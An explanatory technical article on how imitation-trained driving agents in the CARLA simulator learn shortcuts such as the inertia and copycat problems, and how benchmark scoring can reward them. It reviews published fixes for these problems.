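# Shortcuts and hidden biases of learned driving agents in the CARLA simulator

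## How driving agents are trained and scored in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. It has virtual towns with roads, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians, and it renders what a car's cameras and other sensors would pick up while driving through them. Researchers use it to train and compare driving agents, which are programs that steer, accelerate and brake a car based on sensor data. Most of these agents are neural networks trained on recordings of a competent driver to imitate how that driver drives.

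Several agents that score well in CARLA rely on shortcuts. They learned to copy a recorded driver that reacted to the road and the traffic, but they react to something that usually accompanies these, such as the car's current speed or a point on the map. Their scores stay high as long as that correlation holds. Recognizing such shortcuts requires some knowledge of how the agents are trained, what inputs they receive, and how benchmarks score a drive.

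### Behavior cloning from a privileged expert

A CARLA agent trained by imitation usually copies another program, called the expert. The expert is described as privileged because it reads the simulator's true state (the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian) and so needs no cameras. It can drive for as long as the computers run. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, collected more than 400 hours of driving in a single town and kept 100 after filtering. Their expert stays in the centre of its lane at 35 km/h and never changes lanes. It slows to about 15 km/h in turns and stops completely when a pedestrian is less than 5 m away.

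Behavior cloning is supervised learning on such recordings. For each recorded moment *i* the dataset holds an observation *o*, a navigation command *c* and the expert's action *a*. Training searches for the network weights θ with which the policy π, the function from inputs to actions, best reproduces those actions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

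Here ℓ measures the gap between the predicted action and the expert's. Codevilla and colleagues used the L1 loss, which takes absolute differences, because it correlates more closely with driving performance than squared error does.

This loss does not measure why a network chose an action. A network that brakes for a pedestrian and one that brakes for something that happens to appear alongside the pedestrian get the same loss on every frame where both are present. The expert's action also barely changes in most frames. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) found that the expert's target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s, or its path by more than half a degree, from the previous frame in only about 40% of frames. In the other 60%, repeating the previous frame's answer is nearly correct.

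The expert's access to privileged information causes a further problem. PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that several recent agents imitate, brakes by default for a pedestrian who is still behind a parked car. The camera image at that moment shows little or no sign of the pedestrian, so the network can only learn to associate the braking with other features of the scene. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted PDM-Lite to brake later and more sharply, about 4 m in front of a visible pedestrian. Agents trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians roughly a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate did not change. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) went further by restricting the expert to information that the agent's sensors could also provide. This raised the agent's score on one benchmark of long routes by about half, with no change to the network.

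### Compounding errors

A cloned policy trains only on situations that the expert got into. If it steers slightly wrong, the car ends up a little off the lane centre, where the recordings hardly cover what to do, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again. These compounding errors are the classic weakness of behavior cloning, and they affect braking too. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe an agent that failed at night to brake for a pedestrian whom its headlights lit up only a few frames before the collision. The expert would have braked earlier, so the recordings probably contained no emergency stop from that position.

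One remedy is to include recoveries from mistakes in the training data. Codevilla and colleagues pushed their expert's steering off course at random moments for 0.5 to 2 seconds, and trained on the corrections but not on the drift. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, mounted a second camera on the expert's car, shifted it by up to 1 m and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and recomputed the correct path from that viewpoint.

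Compounding errors are also why researchers want a simulator. Open-loop evaluation compares an agent's outputs on recorded frames with the expert's. The agent's mistakes never change the next frame, so they cannot build up. In closed-loop evaluation, the agent's actions move the car and so change its next input. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) points out that closed-loop tests are limited to simulation for safety reasons, and that recorded real-world data only partly supports them.

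### Inputs, outputs and the controller

The car that the agent drives is the ego vehicle. Its agent may receive:

- Camera images and often LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. CARLA's public leaderboard allows up to eight cameras and two LiDAR units.
- Ego speed, the car's own measured speed. Codevilla and colleagues include it because a network with a single image cannot otherwise work out when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed.
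- Past frames, from which a network can infer how the ego vehicle and everything around it have been moving.
- A navigation command (NC), a discrete instruction such as "turn right at the next intersection". It settles which way to go at a junction and holds no information about where the lane runs.
- A target point (TP), a map coordinate on the route ahead, normally at the lane centre.

Commands and target points both come from the route, which CARLA describes as a list of coordinates, each paired with a command. The points were about 30 m apart on average in tests by Jaeger and colleagues, but they can be 200 m apart in the newer version of the leaderboard, according to Zimmerlin and colleagues. CARLA's official rules, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, include a warning about these points: "Do not rely on these as your principal mechanism to navigate the environment."

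Driving agents have two main kinds of output. The agent of Codevilla and colleagues directly outputs control values for steering, throttle and brake. Most later agents output waypoints, the positions that the ego vehicle should occupy at fixed times in the near future. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, use eight waypoints 250 milliseconds apart. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues explain this preference by noting that a recorded trajectory is less noisy than recorded control values and reflects the expert's plan more consistently.

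A controller converts waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. It is usually a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. To steer, the controller of Jaeger and colleagues takes the first waypoint at least 2.25 m from the car's centre, or 3 m at higher speeds, and turns the wheel to reduce the angle between the car's heading and the direction to that waypoint. To set the target speed, it divides the distance between the waypoints half a second and one second ahead by the half second between them. If they are 3 m apart, the target speed is 6 m/s, and the controller adjusts throttle and brake to reach it.

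Waypoints encode both path and speed, and closely spaced points mean slow driving. When the car should stand still, all the points fall on one spot and no longer define a steering direction.

### Route Completion, Infraction Score and Driving Score

Research groups submit agents to CARLA's leaderboard, a test server whose scoring most other CARLA benchmarks also use. Route Completion (RC) is the percentage of the route that the agent drove. The Infraction Score (IS) starts at 1 and decreases with every infraction. The Driving Score (DS) is RC multiplied by IS, and the final result is its average over all routes.

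In the version most research uses, each infraction multiplies IS by a fixed coefficient. *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado et al., 2024) lists these as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. An agent that drives 80% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light has an IS of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and a DS of 80 × 0.42 = 33.6. If it had stopped for good halfway, before either infraction, its DS would have been 50.

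On long routes, an agent can therefore raise its DS by stopping early. Let *x* be the fraction of the route driven, *L* the route's length in kilometres and *I* the factor by which IS is multiplied, on average, for each kilometre driven. Then DS is roughly 100 · *x* · *I*^(*Lx*), which peaks at *x* = −1/(*L* ln *I*). Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated *I* at 0.43 and *L* at 10.3 km for their own agent, so DS should peak after about 1.2 km. When they made the agent stop after about 1.5 km on routes in an unfamiliar town, its RC fell from 50 to 11 but its DS rose from 1.1 to 3.7.

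Their proposed replacement, the Normalized Driving Score, multiplies RC by *I*, a penalty that depends on infractions per kilometre rather than their total, so driving further never lowers the score by itself. CARLA's organisers changed the formula differently. Since March 2025, the leaderboard has divided by a sum that grows with infractions instead of multiplying penalties, and CARLA advises against comparing results from before and after the change. Jaeger, Zimmerlin, Nguyen and their colleagues all report scores in the older, multiplicative form.

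The leaderboard evaluator ends a route when the car strays more than 30 m from it or when the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. A cue that keeps the car near its route, or just keeps it moving, therefore protects route completion (RC) regardless of its other effects.

### The benchmarks

Six sets of test routes recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Routes | Route length | May agents train in the test towns? |
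|---|---|---|---|
| NoCrash | 25 for each of three traffic levels | Varies, within one small town | Town01 yes, Town02 no |
| Longest6 | 36 | About 1.5 km | Yes (Towns 01–06) |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | 1 to 2 km | Yes (Towns 01–06) |
| LAV routes | 4, each in 4 weathers | About 1.5 km | No (Towns 02 and 05) |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | About 150 m | Yes |
| Town13 validation | 20 | 12.4 km on average | No |

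NoCrash, by Codevilla and colleagues, reports the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal in time without a collision, instead of DS. Running a red light does not count as failure. In *TransFuser*, Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) built Longest6 from the six longest routes in each of six towns and dropped the stop-sign penalty. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) moved Longest6 to a newer version of CARLA, creating Longest6 v2. Background traffic there drives up to 80 km/h, two to three times faster than before, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The LAV routes are named after an earlier driving agent.

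Bench2Drive has five very short routes for each of 44 scenarios, such as a blocked lane or a pedestrian stepping out (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025, *PlanT 2.0*). Besides DS, it reports a success rate, the share of routes with a perfect score. By contrast, each Town13 route has around 100 scenarios.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser v6, the latest in a line of agents that began with TransFuser and continued with TransFuser++ (also called TF++ or TFv5). It reaches a DS of 95 on Bench2Drive, 62 on Longest6 v2 and 3.5 on the Town13 routes. Adding Town13 to its training data raises the last score only to 5.3, which suggests that long routes and multiplied penalties account for most of the drop. Unfamiliar streets still matter, since the same addition raises the agent's Normalized Driving Score from 4.0 to 14.7, an improvement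 that barely shows in plain DS.

Small differences between scores are not very reliable. Codevilla and colleagues trained one network twelve times with different random seeds, and its success rate in traffic could change by up to 42%. Jaeger and colleagues therefore train every variant three times and test each resulting network three times.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training data and scores well on the benchmark but fails when the cue it relies on changes. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something correlated with the expert's action instead of on the action's cause. The two often occur together, but causal confusion describes how the policy chooses its action, while a shortcut also involves a benchmark that fails to expose the problem. Codevilla and colleagues took the idea of causal confusion from earlier work on imitation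 learning and identified a case of it in CARLA. In this case, called the inertia problem, a stopped car stays stopped because zero speed nearly always occurred with no throttle in training. They add that recorded demonstrations alone cannot distinguish a spurious correlate from a true cause. Doing so requires an explicit causal model or demonstrations gathered while the learner itself is driving.

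An agent that relies on a cue has not necessarily learned a shortcut. Ego speed and target points both carry information that a driver needs, and Jaeger and colleagues found that steering toward a nearby target point can bring a drifting car back into its lane.

The expert is normally a program, so its rules often explain exactly why the cue predicts its action. For example, an expert that always drives along the lane centre will pass through every map point that lies there.

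The benchmark could reward the cue through its scoring formula or a shutdown rule, or because the agent trained in the same town and met the same kind of scenario there.

A common way to test whether an agent relies on a misleading cue rather than the real cause of the right action is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and measures the effect. Retraining a network without ego speed shows how much the score depends on that input, but it also removes the legitimate information the input carries. A more direct test changes only the cue at test time, or puts the car in a situation where the cue points to the wrong action. Jaeger and colleagues did the latter when they forced cars out of their lanes and looked at where the predicted waypoints led. Such a situation may be unlike anything in the training data, so a failure can come from unfamiliarity as well as from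 reliance on the cue.

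## Ego speed and the inertia problem

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion that Codevilla and colleagues traced to ego speed. Their agents stopped too often and had trouble setting off again after a stop, for instance at a red light.

### How a stopped car learns to stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues recorded their expert every 100 milliseconds. If the expert waits 20 seconds at a red light, the recording gains about 200 frames with zero speed and no throttle. When the light turns green, the expert presses the throttle and the car starts moving within a frame or two, so only those one or two frames show throttle at zero speed. Queues add many more stationary frames, because the expert stops whenever the car ahead is closer than 5 m and the town has 30 to 70 other vehicles.

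Now take a network that looks only at speed and must therefore give one throttle value *q* for all stopped frames. If the expert pulls away with throttle *u*, the L1 loss summed over 202 frames is

$$200\,q + 2\,(u - q) = 2u + 198\,q, \qquad 0 \le q \le u$$

This is smallest at *q* = 0, so the best available answer is never to press the throttle, which gives an average loss of about 0.01*u* per frame. With squared error, the best *q* would be 2*u*/202, about a hundredth of the expert's throttle, which still would not move a car.

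The real network also gets the image, which shows the traffic light that makes the expert leave. But Codevilla and colleagues crop and shrink the image to 200 by 88 pixels, so the light covers very few of them. Learning to read the light lowers the loss on the stopped frames by at most that hundredth of *u*, so training pushes the network only weakly toward doing so.

In a closed loop, the habit sustains itself because zero speed leads to no throttle, which keeps the speed at zero in the next frame. Unlike a car that has left its lane through compounding errors, the stuck car is in one of the most common states in the dataset, and its output on any single frame is the one the expert would most likely have given.

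Error on recorded data therefore gives little warning. Codevilla and colleagues used the error on two hours of held-out driving to decide when to stop training, but one or two wrong frames per red light barely change that average. They also trained an older eight-layer network on the same recordings. It was too small to learn the more complex actions and fit only the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights.

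### More data, more standing still

A stuck agent runs out of time and fails its NoCrash episode. To separate inertia from other failures, Codevilla and colleagues counted the episodes in which the agent had stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before the timeout. They trained agents on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, with four random seeds for each amount. The share of episodes that failed because of inertia grew with the amount of data.

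On most tests, the best agents had trained on only 10 hours of recordings, although more data normally helps a network generalise. The paper's explanation is that the recordings did not become more varied in proportion to their volume. All 100 hours come from one town in four kinds of weather, so each extra hour mostly adds more of what the expert does most of the time.

In their breakdown of failures, timeouts in an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather rose from 4% of episodes after 10 hours of training data to 42% after 100 hours. Success fell from 91% to 55%. The town had no cars or pedestrians, so a red light was the only good reason to stop. Yet the agent trained on 100 hours crossed 78% of lights on red, against 64% for the agent trained on 10 hours. The extra timeouts are therefore hard to explain as caution and fit inertia well.

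The jump in timeouts from 4% to 42% probably overstates the typical effect. Timeouts have other causes besides inertia, and in the new town under familiar weather they fell from 13% to 8% with the larger dataset. These percentages also average repeated test runs, not repeated trainings. When Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed, one crashed into other vehicles more, while the other timed out more and tended to stop even when there was no danger. The inertia counts averaged over four trainings are better evidence for the trend.

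### The speed-prediction branch

Their fix keeps ego speed as an input and adds a second task. A ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image-recognition network, turns the camera image into 512 numbers. One set of layers combines these with the measured speed and outputs steering, throttle and brake. Another set, the speed-prediction branch, predicts the car's speed from the 512 numbers alone. Both tasks train the image network together.

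To do well on the added task, the image network has to pick up visual signs of the right speed, such as free road ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The layers that choose the throttle can then use these features and should depend less on the speedometer. Codevilla and colleagues called the network without the branch CILR and the one with it CILRS. The table gives both networks' success rates on NoCrash, in percent.

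| Traffic | CILR, training town and weather | CILRS, training town and weather | CILR, new town and weather | CILRS, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The largest gain, 24 points, comes in the empty town under new conditions, where standing still for no apparent reason should reduce success the most. The gain in regular traffic there is no bigger than the spread between test runs. In dense traffic the gain is 11 points, with a standard deviation of 8 for CILRS. The benefit also depends oddly on the weather, as the branch raised success in the new town's empty streets only from 60% to 66% under familiar weather.

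Codevilla and colleagues did not call the branch a solution, because they still saw agents get stuck after adding it. The branch makes the visual cues easier to use, but agents probably still get stuck because the measured speed feeds directly into the choice of throttle and the recordings contain a hundred or more frames of standing for every frame of setting off. Staying stopped whenever the car is stopped therefore gives as low a training loss on those frames as it did before.

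### Removing speed and forcing the car to creep

An agent can get stuck even without ego speed as an input, which suggests that ego speed is not the only cause of the problem. The agent in *TransFuser* receives camera images, LiDAR and a target point but no ego speed, and it still got stuck. Chitta and colleagues added a rule to the controller to free it. When the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than they expected any red light to last, the controller sets a target speed of 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds. The car creeps forward by at most 6 m, which may be enough to change its sensor input.

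Creeping into a queue would cause collisions, so the rule keeps the car stopped if the LiDAR detects anything in a small rectangle in front of it.

Chitta and colleagues then trained a version with ego speed as an input and tested both versions on Longest6, with and without creeping.

| Ego speed as input | Creeping | Driving Score | Route Completion | Infraction Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.4 | 78.3 | 0.63 |
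| No | Yes | 56.7 | 92.3 | 0.62 |
| Yes | No | 37.3 | 64.3 | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 45.4 | 86.2 | 0.52 |

Creeping adds 14 points of Route Completion even for the agent that gets no speed input. Chitta and colleagues concluded that something other than the speed input, such as the imbalance in the training data, may be a key contributor to inertia. Their recordings have the same imbalance in a milder form. They stored two frames per second, so a 20-second wait gives 40 frames. The labels are the expert's next four positions, so the labels for the last few frames before departure already show movement. Still, perhaps nine in ten of the waiting frames train the network to stay stopped. Even without a speed input, a network can probably tell that its vehicle is stationary, for instance from a car close ahead at a junction.

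Adding ego speed as an input seems to make driving worse. Without creeping, the agent with speed input completed 14 points less of its routes. Creeping recovered most of that distance, but the Infraction Score dropped from 0.65 to 0.52, so the Driving Score stayed low. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the speed version was trained only once and the version without speed scored anywhere from 49.5 to 56.7 across three trainings. Depending on which of those trainings is used for comparison, adding speed lowered the score by somewhere between 4 and 11 points.

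Chitta and colleagues also tried the LiDAR check during all driving instead of only while creeping. On Longest6, where they had tuned the size of the rectangle, this raised a single network's Driving Score from 42.5 to 49.5. On the secret routes of the CARLA leaderboard, it lowered the score from 50.6 to 41.9 and Route Completion by 15 points. They described creeping as a simple fix that "deserves more study" and listed a principled solution to the inertia problem among the main open problems for imitation learning in driving.

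Leaving out speed did this agent little harm, partly because its expert drove slowly. The expert had three target speeds: 4 m/s normally, 3 m/s inside junctions, and zero when it predicted a collision or a red-light violation. A network can therefore infer its own speed fairly well if it can detect whether it is in a junction and whether something blocks the way. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues listed speed among the inputs already known to cause shortcut learning in driving, and they too noted that all the agents they examined drove below 35 km/h.

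### Predicting speed from the surrounding traffic

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tried to find the real causes of the expert's speed and train on those alone. In their system, CIM, an existing imitation-trained planner generates a trajectory from the road layout, and a separate chain of networks sets the speed.

That chain starts from a small bird's-eye image showing the boxes of the surrounding vehicles. A β-VAE compresses the image into 128 numbers. This is a network trained to rebuild its input from a short code, with an extra penalty that encourages each number in the code to represent a separate feature of the scene. Samsami and colleagues then test which of the 128 numbers are causes of speed, using Granger causality. A series *X* Granger-causes a series *Y* if knowing the past of *X* improves the prediction of *Y*.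 Formally, for some number of steps ahead *h*,

$$\sigma_Y(h \mid \Omega^t) < \sigma_Y(h \mid \Omega^t \setminus \{X^i\}_{i=0}^t)$$

where Ω is all the relevant information up to time *t* and σ is the mean squared error of the prediction. Two of the 128 numbers passed. Changing one of them moves the cars in front of and behind the ego vehicle, and changing the other alters the number of cars in front. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of these two numbers.

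CIM uses the car's current speed only at the end, when the controller subtracts it from the predicted speed and applies throttle if the difference is positive. A standing car therefore gets throttle whenever the predicted speed is above zero. In a cloned policy like CILR, a speed reading of zero tends to suppress the throttle instead.

Samsami and colleagues tested CIM on 100 navigation tasks in the training town and 100 in a new one. They counted a failure as inertia if the car had almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before the timeout, a stricter criterion than the 8 seconds used by Codevilla and colleagues. In the training town, CIM failed through inertia in 6% of tasks and through collisions with cars in 14%, compared with 40% and 25% for the planner that supplies its trajectories, used by itself. In the new town, CIM's inertia and collision rates were 7% and 31%, and the planner's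 were 30% and 44%.

Both the stuck rate and the collision rate are reported because an agent can lower one by letting the other rise. A baseline that drove the same trajectories at constant speed never got stuck but hit another car in 71% of tasks.

The causal selection contributed little to these results. A variant that fed all 128 numbers to the speed network did about as well as the full system in the training town, with an inertia rate of 4% and a collision rate of 18%. Selection helped somewhat when both versions had to adapt to a third town from only 100 samples, where the total failure rate was 29% with selection and 38% without it. Replacing the β-VAE with an ordinary VAE, which does not push the numbers to represent separate features, hurt performance far more, and the car got stuck in 77% of tasks.

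Granger's test also identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that influences the outcome, and CIM's input leaves out traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in their busy towns, where another car usually waits in front of the ego vehicle at a light. But the movement of the car ahead is itself a correlate of the light, and a model that relies on it would fail when the ego vehicle is first in the queue. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a car gets stuck less often when its speed is predicted from a good description of the surrounding traffic than when its whole trajectory is cloned.

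### Training the network on reasons to stop

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, kept the speed input. Their agent also receives its steering, throttle and brake values from the previous step, which exposes it to the copycat problem, the tendency to repeat the previous action. They tried to make these inputs safe by training the network to recognise why a driver would stop.

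The network is a transformer, an architecture in which every piece of the input can draw on every other. It handles the car's state as one extra token, or input vector, next to 72 tokens from the image. Before it produces any driving command, it has to estimate how strongly the expert is reacting to a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The recordings of Codevilla and colleagues contain these three values, each between 0 and 1, because the expert program knows why it is slowing down. The added stop/go loss is the average error over the three:

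$$\mathcal{L}_{SG} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(|S_{TL} - \bar S_{TL}| + |S_P - \bar S_P| + |S_o - \bar S_o|\big)$$

*S* is the network's estimate for lights (*TL*), pedestrians (*P*) and other vehicles (*o*), and the bar marks the recorded value. Ego speed is a poor shortcut for this task, since it is zero whether the car is waiting for a light or for a pedestrian. The result feeds into the layers that choose steering, throttle and brake. Cultrera and colleagues also add random noise to the state during training, with a standard deviation of 1 on a speed scale from 0 to 10, so that an exact zero is a less reliable signal.

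They used the 8-second criterion on NoCrash. In the training town and weather, a version without the stop/go stage failed through inertia in 17% of episodes in empty streets, 9% in regular traffic and 16% in dense traffic. With the stage, the rates were 1%, 1% and 6%, and success rose from 73% to 98%, from 60% to 90% and from 30% to 50%. The version without the stage is also a smaller network, which could explain part of the gap. However, keeping the full network and removing only the stop/go loss gave success rates of 80%, 56% and 28%, so the loss clearly matters.

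On unfamiliar streets and in unfamiliar weather, the agent of Cultrera and colleagues succeeded slightly more often than CILRS in regular traffic (58% against 56%) and dense traffic (28% against 24%), but less often on empty streets (84% against 90%). They attribute the deficit on empty streets to their much smaller image network. They also suspect that speed prediction makes CILRS overcompensate for inertia and collide more, but they did not test CILRS without its speed-prediction branch.

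Replacing the state token in Cultrera and colleagues' agent with random numbers, while keeping the stop/go loss, cut success in the training town from 98% to 82% in empty streets and from 50% to 20% in dense traffic. In *TransFuser*, the agent did better without speed as an input. Much of this difference probably comes from what the agents output. Cultrera and colleagues' agent outputs throttle directly, and the right amount depends on the current speed, while TransFuser outputs waypoints and its controller works out the throttle. The random numbers also replaced the previous steering, throttle and brake values, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed.

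The most useful finding of Cultrera and colleagues may be that the 8-second criterion also seems to count perception errors. They examined 50 episodes in which the car still got stuck at traffic lights. For each, they took the part of the image that the network weighted most heavily and searched the training images for the regions with the most similar internal features. In 56% of the cases where the car stood at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light. Another 18% matched a pedestrian crossing and 3% a vehicle. Correcting these apparent misreadings requires better vision, whereas correcting a learned habit of standing still requires a change in the data or the inputs. Some of the failures that other groups counted as inertia may have had the same cause.

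The simulator can also cause a standstill. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker and colleagues describe a deadlock in which their agent waits for a standing pedestrian to cross, but the script controlling the pedestrian doesn't start the crossing until the car comes closer. They avoided it by showing the agent only moving pedestrians.

### Without speed on faster roads

PlanT 2.0 is a planner that reads the positions and speeds of surrounding objects from the simulator instead of from cameras, and it drives on CARLA's newer leaderboard. Ego speed matters more there because the leaderboard enforces minimum speeds and some of its roads have limits far above the speeds of earlier tests. With firm braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 1 m to stop from 4 m/s, the usual speed of TransFuser's expert. It needs 12 m from 50 km/h and 69 m from 120 km/h.

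*PlanT 2.0* nevertheless leaves ego speed out. Gerstenecker and colleagues tried including it in preliminary experiments and found that causal confusion hurt performance more than the input helped. They give no figures and do not describe the failures, but they note that the result agrees with those of Codevilla and colleagues and of *TransFuser*.

The planner does receive the speed limit, as one of four values, because it cannot read road signs. Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the limit from 50 to 100 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road. As it rose, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They conclude that the planner treats a high limit as a sign that the car is going fast and therefore needs a longer distance to brake. This would be a good guess in recordings of an expert that usually drives near the limit.

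A planner that assumes a high speed is dangerous when the car is actually slow. The planner's waypoints are 0.25 seconds apart, and the controller takes its target speed from the distance between the third and the fourth. A car might have just turned onto a 120 km/h road and be moving at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out. If the planner outputs the braking trajectory of a car travelling at 33 m/s, the third and fourth waypoints are about 6.6 m apart even under firm braking. The controller then sets a target speed of 26 m/s and accelerates. Gerstenecker and colleagues warn that a slow car may stop braking or speed up to match a familiar braking trajectory. Their test shows the shift in the planned stopping point, but they do not report how often this shift causes a collision.

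A second reported failure also involves the missing speed. When a parked car was about to pull out less than 6 m ahead, the planner predicted normal driving at 36 km/h, even though the ego vehicle might already have stopped to let it in.

They think a better controller would not solve the pedestrian problem because the mistake is already in the waypoints. They suggest either adding a separate classifier that decides when to brake for a hazard or restoring ego speed as an input, which had lowered their scores.

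## Copying the previous action from past frames

In several experiments, driving policies that received a short history of frames drove worse than policies that received only the latest image. This happened even though past frames contain useful information that a single image lacks, such as how fast the other cars are moving or that a pedestrian has just walked behind a van. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained two networks of identical design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them the car's past positions as an extra input. That network predicted held-out recordings better. When the two drove, however, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and collided about twice as often, although the numbers varied a lot between runs.

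Past frames also show the expert's previous action, which the expert usually continues. A network can therefore fit the recordings well by inferring that action and repeating it, a shortcut known as the copycat problem.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of how extra input can make a policy worse. A car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two networks train on the same images, one with the dashboard visible and one with it masked, and both reach a low training loss. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard masked brakes for pedestrians. The other brakes only when the light is on, and because the light comes on only after the car starts braking, it never brakes.

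In the recordings, the brake light is correlated with the expert's braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. De Haan and colleagues trace this to the previous state and action, which influence every part of the current observation, including parts that play no role in the expert's decision. Once the trained policy drives, its own actions replace the expert's, so the brake light no longer predicts correct braking, although the pedestrian's presence still does.

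Their main experiment deliberately added the previous action to the policy's input. They used MountainCar (a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. One version of the policy received the previous action as an additional number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the unchanged screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the policy with the previous action had lower error on held-out data but scored fewer points.

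Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs are the real causes. In MountainCar, each of the three inputs (two real causes and the previous action) carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action. But each added less than 0.03 bits to what the previous state and action already provided, because the current state depends almost entirely on that previous state and action. A statistical test on the recordings would indicate that none of the inputs matters. The Granger test that Samsami and colleagues used to select inputs for CIM could miss real causes for the same reason.

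De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then let it act with different subsets and kept the inputs associated with higher scores. In MountainCar and Hopper this took tens of episodes. For the Atari games, they first compressed each screen to 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the procedure kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol for the previous action. A driving agent would have to make mistakes on the road to learn this way, which is practical in a simulator.

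### One wrong frame in a hundred

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argued that many reported cases of causal confusion come down to a single misleading cue, the expert's previous action. They expect a policy to copy when two conditions hold:

- The expert's actions are strongly correlated over time.
- The policy can easily recover past actions from the observations it receives.

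In driving recordings from CARLA, the action usually changes little from one frame to the next, and the previous action is easy to recover from past frames. In the 100 hours of driving that Codevilla and colleagues recorded, the action hardly changes between 69% of consecutive frames and changes substantially between only 9%. Two frames show how far the car has moved, and a third shows whether it was speeding up or slowing down, which largely reveals how the driver used the pedals. Some agents, such as that of Cultrera and colleagues, receive the previous action directly as an input.

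Suppose an expert drives for ten seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. The expert accelerates (action 1) for the first 60 frames, then a pedestrian steps out and the expert brakes (action 0) for the last 40. A policy that repeats the previous recorded action is wrong only on frame 61, where it predicts 1. From frame 62 on, the previous recorded action is 0, so the policy is right again. Its mean squared error over the 100 frames is 0.01.

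When this policy drives the car itself, no expert brakes on frame 61. The policy's own previous action was to accelerate, so it accelerates on frame 62 and every frame after that. Its only error on the recording is at the frame where the expert reacted to the pedestrian, and the 39 correct predictions that follow depended on that reaction.

Now compare a policy that reads the image and brakes on time, but is off by 0.11 on every frame. It would probably stop for the pedestrian. Its mean squared error is 0.0121, so training prefers the copying policy. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this comparison into a general condition. Let ε be the share of frames in which the action changes unpredictably, and suppose that copying has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 on the rest. Behavior cloning then prefers copying to the policy that drives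 best, whose parameters are θ^R, whenever

$$\text{MSE}(\theta^{R}) > \varepsilon$$

Smoother driving lowers the right-hand side. Poor images, noisy demonstrations or a network that is hard to train raise the left-hand side. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy could drive well and have a lower error than copying. The condition is stricter with the L1 loss that the CARLA experiments use. In the example, the policy that reads the image would then need an average error below 0.01.

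A policy that copies the previous action can still have a low error on held-out recordings, because those recordings also contain the expert's previous actions. Wen and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for copying in the policy's actions when it acts alone. They cloned policies for six simulated robots from two consecutive frames of joint positions. Then they trained a small network to predict each action from only the nine actions before it. The network predicted the policies' actions more accurately than the experts', with an error about 3 times lower for one robot and 38 times lower for another. Policies that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

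### How copying differs from inertia

Wen and colleagues (2021) treat the inertia problem as a special case of the copycat problem. When a car is waiting at a red light, its previous action is "no throttle", and an agent that keeps repeating this action never leaves. In this situation, the inertia and copycat explanations predict the same behaviour.

Inertia and copying differ in the cue the network uses and in how many situations they affect. Inertia depends on a speed of zero, which a network can read from its speed input without past frames, and its only result is a car that stays stopped. Copying depends on the previous action, whatever it was, and requires past frames or a direct record of that action. At 10 m/s, the speed input does not show whether the driver was accelerating or braking, so an agent with one frame and a speedometer has nothing to copy, while an agent with a history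 can keep accelerating toward a pedestrian. Inertia is a special case of the broader copying problem because zero speed reveals the last action almost completely.

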